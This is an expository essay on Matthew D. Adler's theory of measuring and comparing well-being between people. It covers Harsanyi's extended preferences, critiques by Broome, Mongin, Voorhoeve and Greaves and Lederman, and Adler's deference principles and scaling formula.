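# Matthew D. Adler on measuring well-being and comparing it between people

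## Why is it hard to say that one person is better off than another?

Matthew D. Adler is an American legal scholar who works on welfare economics and moral philosophy. He is the Richard A. Horvitz Professor of Law at Duke University, where he is also professor of economics, philosophy and public policy. He mainly studies how governments should judge policies by their effects on people's well-being, which requires some way of comparing how well off different people are. He develops one in a series of works beginning with *Harsanyi 2.0* (2011), which revises ideas from the economist John Harsanyi. Next came the book *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012), the article *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (2014), a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Well-Being and Public Policy* (2016) and the textbook *Measuring Social Welfare* (2019). With the economist Koen Decancq he wrote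 *Well-Being Measurement* (2021), a working paper that became a book chapter in 2022. Adler (2026) lists some later work on the same question in his curriculum vitae, including a 2020 chapter on valuing health, a 2025 encyclopedia entry on prioritarianism with Nils Holtug, and the book *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (2025), about the regulation of fatal risks.

### The social welfare function

A social welfare function is a rule that ranks outcomes by the well-being number each member of a population has in them. Suppose a population has two members, Muriel and Nate. Under one policy, Muriel's number is 25 and Nate's is 1. Under another, Muriel's is 16 and Nate's is 9. A utilitarian function ranks outcomes by the sum of the numbers, so the first policy ranks higher, with 26 against 25.

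Prioritarianism is the view that a gain in well-being matters more, morally, the worse off the person who receives it. The version that Adler defends in *Well-Being and Equity*, a draft of his 2012 book, applies a function that rises more and more slowly to each person's number, then adds the results. If that function is the square root, the first policy scores 5 + 1 = 6 and the second scores 4 + 3 = 7, so the prioritarian picks the second.

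Both verdicts depend on Muriel's numbers and Nate's being on the same scale. If someone doubles Nate's numbers and leaves Muriel's alone, the totals become 27 and 34, and the utilitarian now favours the second policy. If someone instead adds 99 to both of Nate's original numbers, making them 100 and 108, the utilitarian ranking stays as it was originally, because it depends only on Muriel losing 9 and Nate gaining 8. But the prioritarian ranking reverses, with 15 for the first policy and roughly 14.4 for the second, because Nate is now the better-off of the two and his gain counts for less.

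A utilitarian needs to compare differences (who gains more), and a prioritarian needs to compare levels (who is better off) as well. Prioritarian functions also need a meaningful zero point because, as Adler and Decancq point out, their rankings can change even when everyone's numbers go up by the same constant. Other rules need only levels. Leximin, for instance, compares the worst-off person in each outcome and moves on to the next worst-off only to break a tie.

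### Where would the numbers come from?

Economists usually infer well-being from preferences. If Muriel prefers one outcome to another, they take her to be better off in the one she prefers. An attribute bundle is the set of features of a life that a policy model records, such as income, health and leisure. Suppose bundle *a* is a well-paid job with two weeks of holiday, and bundle *b* is a job with three quarters of the pay and ten weeks of holiday. Muriel prefers *a* to *b*, and Nate prefers *b* to *a*.

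Muriel prefers *a* to *b*, which supports the claim that she is better off with *a* than she would be with *b*. Nate's preference supports the opposite claim about him. If both have *a*, these rankings don't show who is better off. Muriel has her favourite and Nate doesn't, but he might do very well with either job and she might do badly with both.

Many economists have concluded that the question of whether one person is better off than another has no answer, or none that anyone could know. The philosopher John Broome traces this view to ordinalism. *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (Broome 1993) describes ordinalism as joining two principles: an alternative is better for a person if and only if she prefers it, and knowledge of her well-being can come only from preferences. Adler notes that economists who refuse to make comparisons between people fall back on criteria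 that don't require them. One is Pareto efficiency, which counts a change as an improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses. Most real policies have losers, so this criterion leaves most of them unranked. Kaldor-Hicks efficiency also approves a change if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

Adler thinks that the mere possibility of compensating a policy's losers is a poor justification for the policy if they are not in fact compensated. In an interview with Abrahamson and Jitendranath (2023), *What Public Policy Can Be*, he also appeals to a theorem. Suppose that well-being is comparable within a life but not between lives. Then the zero and unit of each person's well-being numbers can be changed separately without losing any real information. The theorem shows that if a social welfare function ranks outcomes the same way after any such change, and prefers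 any outcome that is better for someone and worse for no one, it must be a serial dictatorship. This means that it ranks outcomes by one person's well-being and considers a second person's only to break ties. Adler takes impartiality between people to be fundamental to ethics, so he wants well-being comparisons between people.

A sceptic could agree that refusing to make comparisons has these bad consequences and still think that there is nothing to compare. Adler and Decancq reply more directly that two people with the same attributes and the same preferences are surely equally well off, which is already a comparison between persons. It is hard to see how a sceptic could answer this, but the reply doesn't help us compare Muriel and Nate, whose preferences differ.

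### Utility from lotteries

Muriel's ranking of *a* over *b* is an ordinal preference, which shows that she prefers *a* but not by how much. Her choices between gambles give more information. Suppose a third bundle, *c*, has nine tenths of the pay and five weeks of holiday, and she ranks it between the other two. She can have either *c* for certain or a lottery that yields *a* with probability *p* and *b* otherwise. She takes the lottery when *p* is close to 1 and *c* when *p* is close to 0. At some probability in between, say 0.7, she is indifferent.

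If we assign 1 to *a* and 0 to *b*, the lottery has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. She is indifferent between the lottery and *c*, so *c* must also get 0.7. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's ranking of lotteries obeys a few consistency axioms, we can assign every bundle a number, called her vNM utility, so that ranking lotteries by expected value reproduces her whole ranking.

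The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary, though. With 30 for *a* and 10 for *b*, bundle *c* gets 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 24, and the new numbers fit the same choices. The step from *b* to *c* is always seven tenths of the step from *b* to *a*.

This freedom causes no problem when we consider only Muriel. But suppose Nate's utilities are 1 for *b*, 0.4 for *c* and 0 for *a*. If both of them hold *c*, Muriel seems better off, by 0.7 to 0.4. If we multiply Nate's utilities by ten, he seems much better off, by 4 to 0.7. Both of Nate's scales imply the same choices between lotteries, so his choices give us no reason to prefer either scale.

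### Harsanyi's proposal

Harsanyi tried to solve this problem by looking for a single ranking that covers both people's lives. He sketched the idea in the 1950s and set it out most fully in a 1977 book. While an ordinary preference ranks outcomes, an extended preference ranks histories, meaning possible lives. In Adler's 2014 paper, a history is a person paired with an outcome, such as "Muriel with *a*" or "Nate with *b*". The person who ranks the histories is the spectator, and the person whose life a history describes is its subject.

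In Adler's reconstruction, a spectator called Raj imagines himself in the position of "Muriel with *a*", with her job, income, health and tastes. He does the same for "Nate with *b*", taking on Nate's tastes, and asks himself which position he would rather have. Harsanyi called this exercise "imaginative empathy".

Including each person's tastes changes the comparison a great deal. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, borrows Amartya Sen's example of a devout Muslim who eats pork and a devout Hindu who eats beef. A spectator who kept his own tastes would be comparing two meals, but Harsanyi's spectator has to compare breaking Muslim law as a devout Muslim with breaking Hindu law as a devout Hindu.

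When two histories have the same subject, Harsanyi's "principle of acceptance" requires Raj to adopt that subject's ranking. He must rank "Muriel with *a*" above "Muriel with *b*" because Muriel does. He uses his own judgement only when the subjects differ.

Raj then ranks lotteries over histories. He might be indifferent, say, between the certainty of being Nate with *b* and a coin toss between being Muriel with *a* and being Nate with *a*. If his ranking of such lotteries obeys the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, one utility function represents all of it. Suppose it looks like this:

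| History | Raj's utility |
| --- | --- |
| Muriel with *a* | 80 |
| Nate with *b* | 60 |
| Muriel with *b* | 50 |
| Nate with *a* | 40 |

The coin toss has an expected value of 60, as it should. Muriel with *a* is better off than Nate with *b*. Moving both of them from *a* to *b* costs Muriel 30 and gains Nate 20. The zero and the unit are as arbitrary as ever, but there is now only one zero and one unit, so any change to them shifts everybody's numbers together and leaves these comparisons standing. (To treat gaps in utility as gaps in well-being takes a further premise about attitudes to risk, which is open to dispute.)

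Harsanyi used this idea to argue for utilitarianism as well as to make comparisons. He argued that a moral judgement is the preference of someone with an equal chance of being each member of society. Such a spectator values an outcome at the average utility of the histories in it, one for each person. Adler is interested in the comparisons, which he wants to use in prioritarian as well as utilitarian functions.

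### Must all spectators agree?

So far the numbers reflect only Raj's preferences. If another spectator, Sally, disagrees with him and ranks "Nate with *b*" above "Muriel with *a*", it is hard to see why Raj's ranking should determine who is better off. Harsanyi assumed that all spectators have the same extended preferences, so they would not disagree in this way. Adler calls this assumption the Convergence premise. Harsanyi's utilitarianism also depends on it. Mongin shows that without it, each spectator ends up with a different average, calculated from the numbers that spectator assigns to everyone else.

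Harsanyi's argument for the premise starts from the causes of preferences. People want different things because their upbringing, biology and circumstances differ, so anyone subject to all the same causes will have the same preferences. The laws of psychology determine a function that takes a person's situation and the causes acting on her and returns a utility. Since these laws are the same for everyone, Harsanyi concluded that the function is too, and that everybody's extended preferences must coincide once the histories include all the causes.

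Broome thinks that this confuses a cause of preference with an object of preference, and he shows the mistake in a simple case. Suppose that your preferences between comfort *c* and excitement *e* fit the function

U = α log *c* + (1 − α) log *e*,

where α is your age divided by 100. Age is a cause here: the older you are, the more weight you put on comfort. Take 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement. With natural logarithms, U is about 3.89 at age 50 and 4.01 at age 80, so you might think that you would prefer to be older. But divide U by α. At any given age this is division by a positive constant, so the new function represents exactly the same preferences between comfort and excitement. Its value for the same bundle falls from about 7.78 at 50 to 5.02 at 80. The function never contained a preference about age, and the apparent one came from an arbitrary choice of scale.

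Harsanyi's universal function also has the problem of separate zeros and units, though less obviously. It contains one ranking of histories for each set of causes, but no information about how numbers from different rankings compare. The utility of Muriel's life calculated under Muriel's causes and the utility of Nate's life calculated under Nate's causes come from different rankings, so the function does not show how they compare.

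Including the causes of the spectator's preferences in what he contemplates doesn't help either, because those causes still influence his preferences while he contemplates them. Broome uses himself as an example. He would rather be an academic, with an academic's characteristics and conditions, than a financial adviser with an adviser's, because an academic has some chance of contributing to knowledge. He knows he wouldn't care about this as an adviser, but he cares about it now, and he expects a financial adviser to have the opposite extended preference.

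Broome finds another argument mixed in with the causal one. If I took on all of Nate's characteristics, nothing of my own personality would be left, so that life would be exactly as good for me as it is for Nate. The same is true of any other spectator, so if people prefer what is better for them, all spectators must rank Nate's and Muriel's lives alike. Broome accepts everything except the link between preference and betterness. Muriel can hardly be better off than Nate because of a preference of mine, even if a life can be better for me *because* I prefer it. If the link is instead that rational and well-informed people tend to prefer what is better for them, it would give agreement only among such people. Broome doubts even this, since he and the adviser seem to differ in their values though neither seems irrational or ignorant. He suspects that those who expect agreement assume that a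 good life consists of a single thing, such as happiness, which every life contains in some definite quantity.

Mongin reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. If we grant Harsanyi a complete psychology that every spectator has mastered, they will all make the same prediction about how far a situation satisfies Muriel's preferences, and perhaps about whether it satisfies hers more than another situation satisfies Nate's. But predicting how satisfied someone's preferences would be isn't the same as preferring to be in that person's position. In Mongin's adaptation of a fable by La Fontaine, a rich, worried banker and a poor, light-hearted shoemaker understand each other's lives perfectly well, but each would rather be the other.

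A defender of Harsanyi could reply that one of the two must be missing something, and that they would agree if both understood fully. Mongin stipulates that they do understand, so the fable can't refute this reply. But the causal argument was supposed to show that such disagreement is impossible, and it doesn't. Mongin does allow that spectators could all agree if they judged directly how well off each subject is, treating well-being as objective. But the comparisons would then no longer be based on anyone's preferences, and the aim was to base them on preferences.

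Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, treats the failure as a reductio ad absurdum of ordinalism. He is sure that people can compare the well-being of different persons, so if preferences can't provide the comparisons, something else must. Adler agrees that the Convergence premise seems untrue, and has separate objections to what Harsanyi asks the spectator to imagine, but he keeps extended preferences and lets spectators differ. Combining their rankings then raises a problem related to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for merging several people's rankings into one can meet a short list of modest-looking conditions. *Aggregating extended preferences* develops the problem and recommends giving up Arrow's condition that the merged ranking of two alternatives may depend only on how people rank those two.

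## How can an observer compare two people's lives?

Disagreement between spectators would matter even if each could do what Harsanyi asks. In his 2014 paper, Adler argues that they often can't, and that the rankings they produce may be unrelated to well-being.

### Becoming Cleopatra

Adler describes a spectator called Sue Dean, born in 1980, who has to imagine herself in two possible lives and say which she prefers. In one she is Cleopatra, whom the Romans imprison for life after the battle of Actium. In the other she is Shakespeare, who struggles for money, has a loving wife and writes *Hamlet*. Sue could have been a man, a monarch or a playwright, but she could hardly have been born in the first century BC or the sixteenth century AD, so she could not have ruled Ptolemaic Egypt or written *Hamlet*. Harsanyi is therefore asking her to choose between two impossible states of affairs. Adler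 calls this the essential-attribute problem. Philosophers disagree about which attributes are essential to a person, but the problem arises if any are.

One of three fixes Adler considers is to let Sue leave out the attributes she can't have and imagine the rest of Cleopatra's life. But the missing attributes may affect how well that life goes. If Sue's memories and experiences are also essential to her, as some views hold, she would have to leave out much of what makes the two lives good or bad. Sue may also struggle with attributes she could have had. If she can barely picture herself as a man, she is unlikely to form a stable preference about being one.

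Alternatively, Sue could compare only what the two lives feel like from the inside. Against this, Adler invents Fakespeare, who has all of Shakespeare's experiences, including the belief that his plays are great, but whose plays are junk. Adler thinks Shakespeare has a much better life. (A hedonist would disagree.)

One repair has the observer imagine the other life in the first person. "Sue Dean is Cleopatra" is hard to make sense of, but Sue can imagine "I am Cleopatra" as an actor imagines being prime minister. Adler replies that Sue knows who she is, so she can only treat this as fiction, and preferences about fiction are a poor guide to well-being. She might prefer the story of an addict who is killed at 50, just after resolving to quit, to that of a contented accountant who dies at 80. If she had amnesia, she could treat both lives as real possibilities, but she would also lack facts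 about herself that she needs for a well-informed preference, such as whether her parents indoctrinated her.

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, in *Matthew D. Adler*, a review of the 2012 book, takes the amnesia version more seriously than Adler does. Applied to Sue, his proposal is that she has forgotten who she is and will soon learn that she has been either Cleopatra or Shakespeare all along. She must say which she would rather learn. This makes sense if having the same body and brain is enough to be the same person. If similar memories and values are also necessary, the amnesiac may have too little in common with either Cleopatra or Shakespeare. Voorhoeve concludes that Adler is right if psychological similarity matters to personal identity or to self-concern.

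The philosophers Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, think that Sue doesn't need amnesia. A sick woman can prefer to be cured while knowing that she won't be, and Sue can prefer being Shakespeare to being Cleopatra while knowing that she is neither. Adler could answer that a cure is at least possible. But on their account, the object of Sue's preference is a possible world together with a person in it (a "centred world"), and a world with Shakespeare in it is possible. Adler calls this pairing a history. Their answer seems to me to require only that Sue can rank such pairs, and it makes the essential-attribute problem look much less serious. It doesn't help with Adler's other criticism.

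### Preferences about the wrong things

Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit knowing. Parfit got what he wanted, but his own life is no better. Adler calls this the "wrong kind of preference" problem. People want some things for moral, aesthetic or religious reasons, and getting those things need not benefit them.

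Harsanyi's spectator has this problem too, even though she considers having the subject's life as her own. Adler describes a society of five people with incomes of $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000. A spectator compares being the poorest with being the richest. If she is impartial between her own interests and everyone else's, she doesn't care which of them she is, since the society is the same either way. But the richest person is surely better off, assuming both want more money. Similarly, a spectator who believes in punishment might prefer being a wrongdoer in prison to being one who escaped, though prison is worse for the prisoner.

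Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, objects that the income example is misplaced. Harsanyi wanted moral preferences from his spectator, and Gandjour says the philosophers Adler cites were discussing only egoistic ones. But Parfit's wish for the stranger's recovery isn't egoistic. Adler also needs the rankings for a different purpose, to measure well-being before anyone makes a moral judgement about its distribution. If he used the impartial spectator's ranking, the richest and the poorest would count as equally well off.

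### From empathy to sympathy

Adler's solution is to replace empathy, which means taking up someone's perspective, with sympathy, which means caring about them for their own sake. He takes the distinction from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who considers a child about to fall down a well. An onlooker can imagine the child's fear and still be indifferent to it, or even enjoy it.

To rank two possible lives of Cleopatra, Sue now asks which she would prefer if she cared only about Cleopatra. For example, would she rather that Cleopatra died from a snakebite or spent her life in a Roman prison? Both outcomes are possible, and neither requires Sue to become someone else. Her moral and aesthetic aims don't affect her ranking, because she is concerned only with Cleopatra's good. When Sue ranks her own possible lives, her sympathy is ordinary self-interest.

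This method fails when there are two subjects. Suppose Robert is comparing Maurice's life in one outcome with Jean's in another. He can't care only about Maurice and only about Jean at the same time. He could do one and then the other, but to prefer one outcome he has to consider both with a single attitude. Adler therefore asks Robert to judge directly which of the two is better off. If his judgements are inconsistent, he should revise them, and Adler shows that Robert can always do this without contradicting his rankings of each subject's own lives.

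An observer could also use direct judgement to compare lives for a single subject, but Adler relies on sympathy there because he wants extended preferences to be real preferences, which must be connected to choice. Robert's sympathy for Maurice can move him to act on Maurice's behalf. His judgement about Maurice and Jean is connected to choice only indirectly, through the beliefs about what makes a life good that also guide his sympathy. Greaves and Lederman think that relying on such judgements abandons the preference-based approach, because a judgement is a belief and not a preference. They seem right that the comparisons that matter most now rest on beliefs, so Adler's account is at best partly preference-based.

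### Pooling the rankings

Adler proposes the Pooling Rule to combine the rankings of spectators who disagree. Under this rule, one life is at least as good as another if and only if every spectator ranks the first at least as high as the second.

Suppose that Ana is poor and healthy, while Ben is rich and in chronic pain. Two spectators, Raj and Tom, rank Ana's life above Ben's, and a third, Sally, ranks Ben's above Ana's. Ana doesn't count as at least as well off as Ben because Sally ranks her life lower, and Ben doesn't count as at least as well off as Ana because Raj and Tom rank his lower. Their lives are therefore not comparable, meaning that neither person is better off and they aren't equally well off. This would still be true if a million more spectators agreed with Raj and Tom. If Sally were indifferent between the two lives, however, Ana would be better off.

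Incomparability is different from equality. If Ana and Ben were equally well off, a small improvement in Ben's life would make him better off than Ana. Under the Pooling Rule, the same improvement would probably change nothing, because Raj and Tom would still rank Ana higher.

### Circularity and paternalism

Adler explains who is better off partly in terms of judgements about who is better off, which looks circular. He replies that the circle isn't vicious, because he explains the relation by people's thoughts about it, not by the relation itself. He compares this to the claim that an object is red if its surface makes it look red to normal observers, which is informative even though the word "red" appears twice. His account also suggests that we can find out who is better off by asking people who are well informed and thinking clearly.

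But an object can look red to someone who has no idea why, whereas a spectator who judges that Ana is better off than Ben usually has reasons, such as that health matters more than money. Ana's health seems to make her better off, whatever anyone judges. Greaves and Lederman raise a similar doubt about defining betterness in terms of belief. They suggest that being cool may just be a matter of being thought cool, but that being good must involve more than being thought good.

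Another worry is that sympathy can be paternalistic. Adler drops Harsanyi's principle of acceptance, so his spectator can care wholeheartedly about a man who prefers an indulgent life to a healthier one and still think he undervalues his health. She can also give his tastes some weight without treating them as decisive. She might think, for example, that great literature adds more to a life than sitcoms do, but only for someone who enjoys it. Readers who dislike this can add a rule that spectators must rank each subject's lives by the subject's own self-interested preferences. Adler leaves the rule optional because philosophers disagree about whether people can be wrong about their own good.

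Gandjour argues that Adler faces a dilemma, because sympathy gives the same results as empathy if he keeps the rule, and he has no theory to justify overriding people's preferences if he drops it. The first objection applies only to comparisons within one person's life, since spectators still have to judge directly between two people. The second is fairer, because Adler describes cases in which a spectator might overrule the subject but gives no general account of when she may. Gandjour also warns of bias if spectators ignore facts such as when a subject lived, but Adler allows them to consider all of a subject's attributes and expects them to be well informed. A further complaint, that vNM utilities don't show how much better off someone is, affects only one of Adler's two proposals for measuring differences. Under the other, spectators judge the differences directly.

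### A trilemma

Greaves and Lederman's main argument is about whether extended preferences can rescue the theory that well-being consists in getting what you prefer. On that theory, a person is better off in one outcome than in another if and only if she prefers the first, provided she is informed, consistent and self-interested.

Two of their characters, Olga and Neil, show the difficulty. Olga would rather be an academic than a banker, and Neil would rather be a banker. Suppose also that Olga would get the better bank job and Neil the better university job, and that everyone would prefer the better job within each profession. Then:

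- Neil as an academic is better off than Olga as an academic, because everyone's extended preferences agree.
- Olga as an academic is better off than Olga as a banker, because she prefers it.
- Olga as a banker is better off than Neil as a banker, because everyone's extended preferences agree.
- Neil as a banker is better off than Neil as an academic, because he prefers it.

This goes round in a circle, even though nobody's own preferences do. Olga ranks both academic lives above both banking lives, and Neil does the reverse. The obvious way out is Harsanyi's principle of acceptance, which would require Olga to rank Neil's lives as Neil does. But Olga may care so much about academic achievement that she would prefer being Neil the academic to being Neil the banker, even with Neil's tastes. Greaves and Lederman see nothing uninformed or inconsistent in that, which leaves three options:

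1. **Allow preferences like Olga's.** The account then conflicts with the theory it was supposed to rescue.
2. **Require that informed, rational preferences never contradict the facts about who is better off.** This supports the principle of acceptance. But whenever two such people have opposite preferences about a pair of lives, neither life can be even as good as the other. One person who regards education as a bane is enough to stop a life with more education from being better than an otherwise similar life with less.
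3. **Require that these preferences match the facts exactly.** Everyone's idealised preferences then coincide. But Robert's would depend on what Sarah's would be, and could be different if she had never existed. They might also be far from anything he actually values. And the explanation runs in a circle, as if 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, where being rational includes believing the truths of mathematics.

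Without his optional rule, Adler takes the first option and lets a spectator overrule the subject, so someone may prefer one of her possible lives without being better off in it. She can't be worse off in it, because she is also a spectator and her own ranking rules this out. This needn't be much of a problem for Adler, since he doesn't hold that well-being is simply whatever people prefer. With the optional rule, he avoids the conflict. Each spectator in the example would then have to give up one of the two judgements about who has the better job to keep her ranking consistent.

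The second option applies to Adler either way. Under the Pooling Rule, a comparison holds only if every spectator agrees with it, so two lives are incomparable if any two spectators rank them in opposite orders. The third option doesn't apply, because he allows idealised spectators to disagree.

### Could another rule do better?

Adler replies that if facts about well-being are simply what idealised spectators agree on, then there is no fact where they disagree. This is consistent, but it could give governments very little guidance. Voorhoeve gives the example of an Epicurean, who ranks lives by pleasure, and a follower of Luther's dictum that the point of life is "suffering and the cross". He thinks that if spectators' views differ this much, too many lives may be incomparable for governments to rank policies. Adler accepts that other rules deserve study.

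Majority voting is the obvious candidate. Suppose that Raj, Sally and Tom also consider a third person, Carl:

| Spectator | Best life | Middle | Worst life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raj | Ana | Ben | Carl |
| Sally | Ben | Carl | Ana |
| Tom | Carl | Ana | Ben |

Majorities rank Ana above Ben, Ben above Carl, and Carl above Ana, which can't be a ranking of well-being.

In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman prove that the problem is general. They consider rules that treat people alike, respect unanimous preferences, make "better off than" transitive and satisfy independence, which means that the ranking of two lives depends only on how spectators rank those two. If people's possible preferences are varied enough, every such rule gives each spectator a veto, so if even one ranks Ana above Ben, Ben cannot come out better off than Ana. They call such rules "spineless".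 Arrow's theorem required a complete ranking, but this one holds even if some lives are incomparable.

The proof begins with a group whose ranking of one pair of lives prevails even when everyone else ranks them the opposite way. Given independence and transitivity, the group's ranking must prevail for every pair. There is therefore exactly one "oligarchy", a group that decides whenever its members agree and in which each member has a veto. Since the rule treats people alike, the oligarchy must include everyone.

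Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up independence, which Adler defends. He grants that it is questionable in Arrow's setting, where a society ranking outcomes may want to know how well off people are. Here the comparisons of well-being are what we are trying to construct, so he asks what relevant information independence could exclude. One answer is how far apart each spectator places two lives. If spectators rank lotteries, their utilities contain some of this information, but Greaves and Lederman use a result of Amartya Sen's to show that a rule can't make use of it while satisfying independence and ignoring each spectator's arbitrary zero and unit. (Adler studies a parallel problem, about idealised advisers whose preferences determine moral facts, in *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (2016).)

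Greaves and Lederman suggest starting from the Kemeny-Young rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the spectators' rankings on the fewest pairs. If all three spectators put Carl last, the rule ranks Ana above Ben. With the rankings in the table, three orders tie, and one of them puts Ben above Ana. It seems odd that opinions about Carl should affect whether Ana is better off than Ben. Greaves and Lederman don't endorse the rule as it stands, because it uses only rankings, and they leave it to others to look for a version that uses utilities.

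Voorhoeve prefers a public standard that doesn't depend on spectators agreeing. In his example, taken from health economics, death at a young age counts as 0 for everyone and 90 years in good health as 1. Suppose a self-interested Epicurean is indifferent between 90 years without pleasure and a gamble with a 20% chance of 90 healthy years and an 80% chance of early death. His life without pleasure then scores 0.2, while a Lutheran's might score 0.9. The government can compare the two without asserting that the Lutheran really is better off. But then it is unclear why a prioritarian should favor the Epicurean, since the reason for doing so was supposed to be that he really is worse off.

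## How can people with different preferences be placed on one scale?

By 2016 Adler had stopped asking many spectators to rank lives and had given the task to one person. The abstract of his 2016 chapter in the *Oxford Handbook* describes an "ethical deliberator" who judges how well off people are in different histories and how large the differences are. We can think of her as an official comparing policies. The chapter also changes what a history is. In the 2014 paper it was a person paired with an outcome, and from 2016 it is an attribute bundle paired with a preference about such bundles. "Muriel with *a*" becomes "bundle *a* with Muriel's preference", and nothing else about Muriel remains. (Adler had used a similar pairing in 2014 to describe what Harsanyi's spectator has to imagine.)

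The deliberator doesn't have to imagine being anyone. Since there is only one deliberator, there are no conflicting rankings to combine, so Adler no longer needs the Pooling Rule. Two deliberators could still disagree, but the principles he now adds greatly reduce what they could disagree about.

### Same history, same well-being

The number *w*(*a*, *R*) measures the well-being of a history with bundle *a* and preference *R*. Because the formula does not depend on who the person is, it presupposes that two people with the same attributes and the same preference are equally well off. Adler and Decancq call this the Same History Principle, and it was their reply to sceptics about comparing well-being between people.

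The principle also lets us compare gains. In a case adapted from theirs, a promotion would do Stacey more good than moving to the country would. If Thom's life before and after such a move would match Stacey's before and after hers in attributes and preference, then the promotion would also do Stacey more good than the move would do Thom. So anyone who accepts comparisons of gains within one life has to accept some comparisons of gains between lives.

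### Deference

Under the Deference Principle, if two histories contain the same preference, the one that this preference ranks higher has more well-being. In symbols, *w*(*a*, *R*) is at least as large as *w*(*a*\*, *R*) if and only if *R* ranks *a* at least as high as *a*\*. In 2014 Adler left a rule of this kind optional. He and Decancq now defend it by appealing to autonomy, though they accept that philosophers dispute it.

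If Philippe prefers his present life to the one a policy would give him, an official who gives the second life a higher score is replacing his view of what makes his life go well with her own. Adler and Decancq say the same about an official who contradicts Philippe and Stacey when they have the same preference and agree on which of them is better off. This is less obvious, because how Philippe compares with Stacey isn't his to decide in the way that his own life is. But the Same History Principle supports it. With Stacey's attributes, Philippe would have exactly her history, so he would be as well off as she is. If he is better off as he is than he would be with her attributes, he is also better off than she is.

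Deference rules out some judgements that look harmless, such as that a person with more of every good thing is always better off. For instance, a deliberator who defers to both Olga and Neil can't also hold that, in each profession, whichever of them has the better job is better off. This is easier to accept given an example that the economists Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020) mention in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*: a banker with a higher salary than another may have the worse life because she wishes she were an artist.

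### Laundering

Some preferences do not deserve deference. Adler and Decancq describe Ann, whose whims contradict each other, and Bob, who formed his preferences by believing fake news. They propose to "launder" preferences first, which means replacing them with the ones people would have if they were well informed and consistent. Laundering might also remove ethically unacceptable preferences, such as sadistic ones. Adler and Decancq require preferences to meet some formal conditions of rationality, but take no position on how much further laundering should go.

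This weakens the appeal to autonomy. Correcting Bob's false beliefs arguably helps him get what he really wants, but an official who removes a sadist's preference because it is wicked isn't deferring to the sadist. Laundering preferences for information and consistency also doesn't solve the "wrong kind of preference" problem. A bundle records only a person's own attributes, so Parfit's wish for the stranger's recovery is excluded. But a monk could be well informed and still want a small income for religious reasons, and he would then count as better off with less income.

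### The formula

Adler extends deference to gambles. If we should respect Philippe's view of which life is better for him, he argues, we should also respect his view of which lottery over such lives is better for him. This is the Lottery Deference Principle: when every history in two lotteries contains the same preference, the deliberator ranks the lotteries as that preference does. *R* therefore has to be a lottery preference, not just an ordinal one. (It may need more laundering, too. Fleurbaey and Zuber would correct for ignorance of the probabilities, loss aversion and bias towards the status quo.)

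If the deliberator's own ranking of lotteries over histories obeys the von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) axioms, there is a function *v* whose expected values rank the lotteries in the same order. Lottery Deference requires the deliberator to rank lotteries whose histories all contain Muriel's preference *R* according to *R*. So if *u* is a vNM utility function for *R*, *u* and *v* represent the same ranking of these lotteries. Two such functions can differ only in their zero and unit, so *v*(*a*, *R*) = *s*·*u*(*a*) + *t*, with *s* > 0.

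These numbers rank gambles, and the Bernoulli principle turns them into a measure of well-being. It says that the deliberator is neutral to risk in well-being, so that a life at level 10 is exactly as good as an even chance of a life at 8 or at 12. (She needn't be neutral to risk in money.) She then ranks lotteries by expected well-being, which means that *w* reproduces the same ranking as *v*. The two can differ only by one zero and one unit that apply to all histories alike, so we can set them equal:

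*w*(*a*, *R*) = *s*·*u*(*a*) + *t*.

Adler and Decancq call this the Fundamental Formula, and *s* and *t* are the scaling factors. The derivation doesn't tie Muriel's factors to Nate's, because Lottery Deference applies only where all the histories contain the same preference. Muriel's factors don't affect comparisons between two histories with her preference, but comparisons between her and Nate depend on both people's factors. The deliberator's only remaining choice is which factors to use.

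### Two anchors

In his 2019 textbook Adler suggests a "high-low" method for choosing the factors. The deliberator picks a high bundle and a low bundle. She judges that everyone with the high bundle is equally well off, whatever their preferences, and likewise for the low bundle. If she assigns 0 to the low bundle and 1 to the high bundle, the factors for each preference must satisfy *s*·*u*(low) + *t* = 0 and *s*·*u*(high) + *t* = 1. These two equations determine *s* and *t*, and *s* is positive as long as everyone prefers the high bundle.

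The following illustration is not Adler's. Two people, A and B, have bundles that consist only of income, in thousands of dollars. A has *u* = √*y* and B has *u* = *y*. With anchors at 0 and 100, A's well-being is √*y*/10 and B's is *y*/100. With anchors at 0 and 400, they are √*y*/20 and *y*/400. Suppose that either person's income could rise from 25 to 36:

| Anchors | A at 25 | A at 36 | A's gain | B at 25 | B at 36 | B's gain |
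| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 100 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 0 and 400 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.09 | 0.0275 |

If only one of them can have the rise, a utilitarian gives it to B with the first pair of anchors and to A with the second. The gains are equal when the high anchor is $121,000, so moving it from $120,000 to $122,000 changes who gets the rise. The deliberator can't use A's and B's preferences to decide which anchor is right, because every choice of anchors fits those preferences equally well.

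She has to judge directly that people are equally well off at each anchor. This is odd for a preference-based account, because it needs two bundles at which preferences make no difference. With more attributes, the high bundle might include wealth and perfect health. Voorhoeve's follower of Luther, who thinks that the point of life is suffering, could rank that bundle above the low one and still care little for either. It isn't clear that he would be as well off with it as an Epicurean. Voorhoeve's own scale has the same form as Adler's, but he offered it only as a public standard. Adler's numbers can measure well-being only if people really are equally well off at each anchor.

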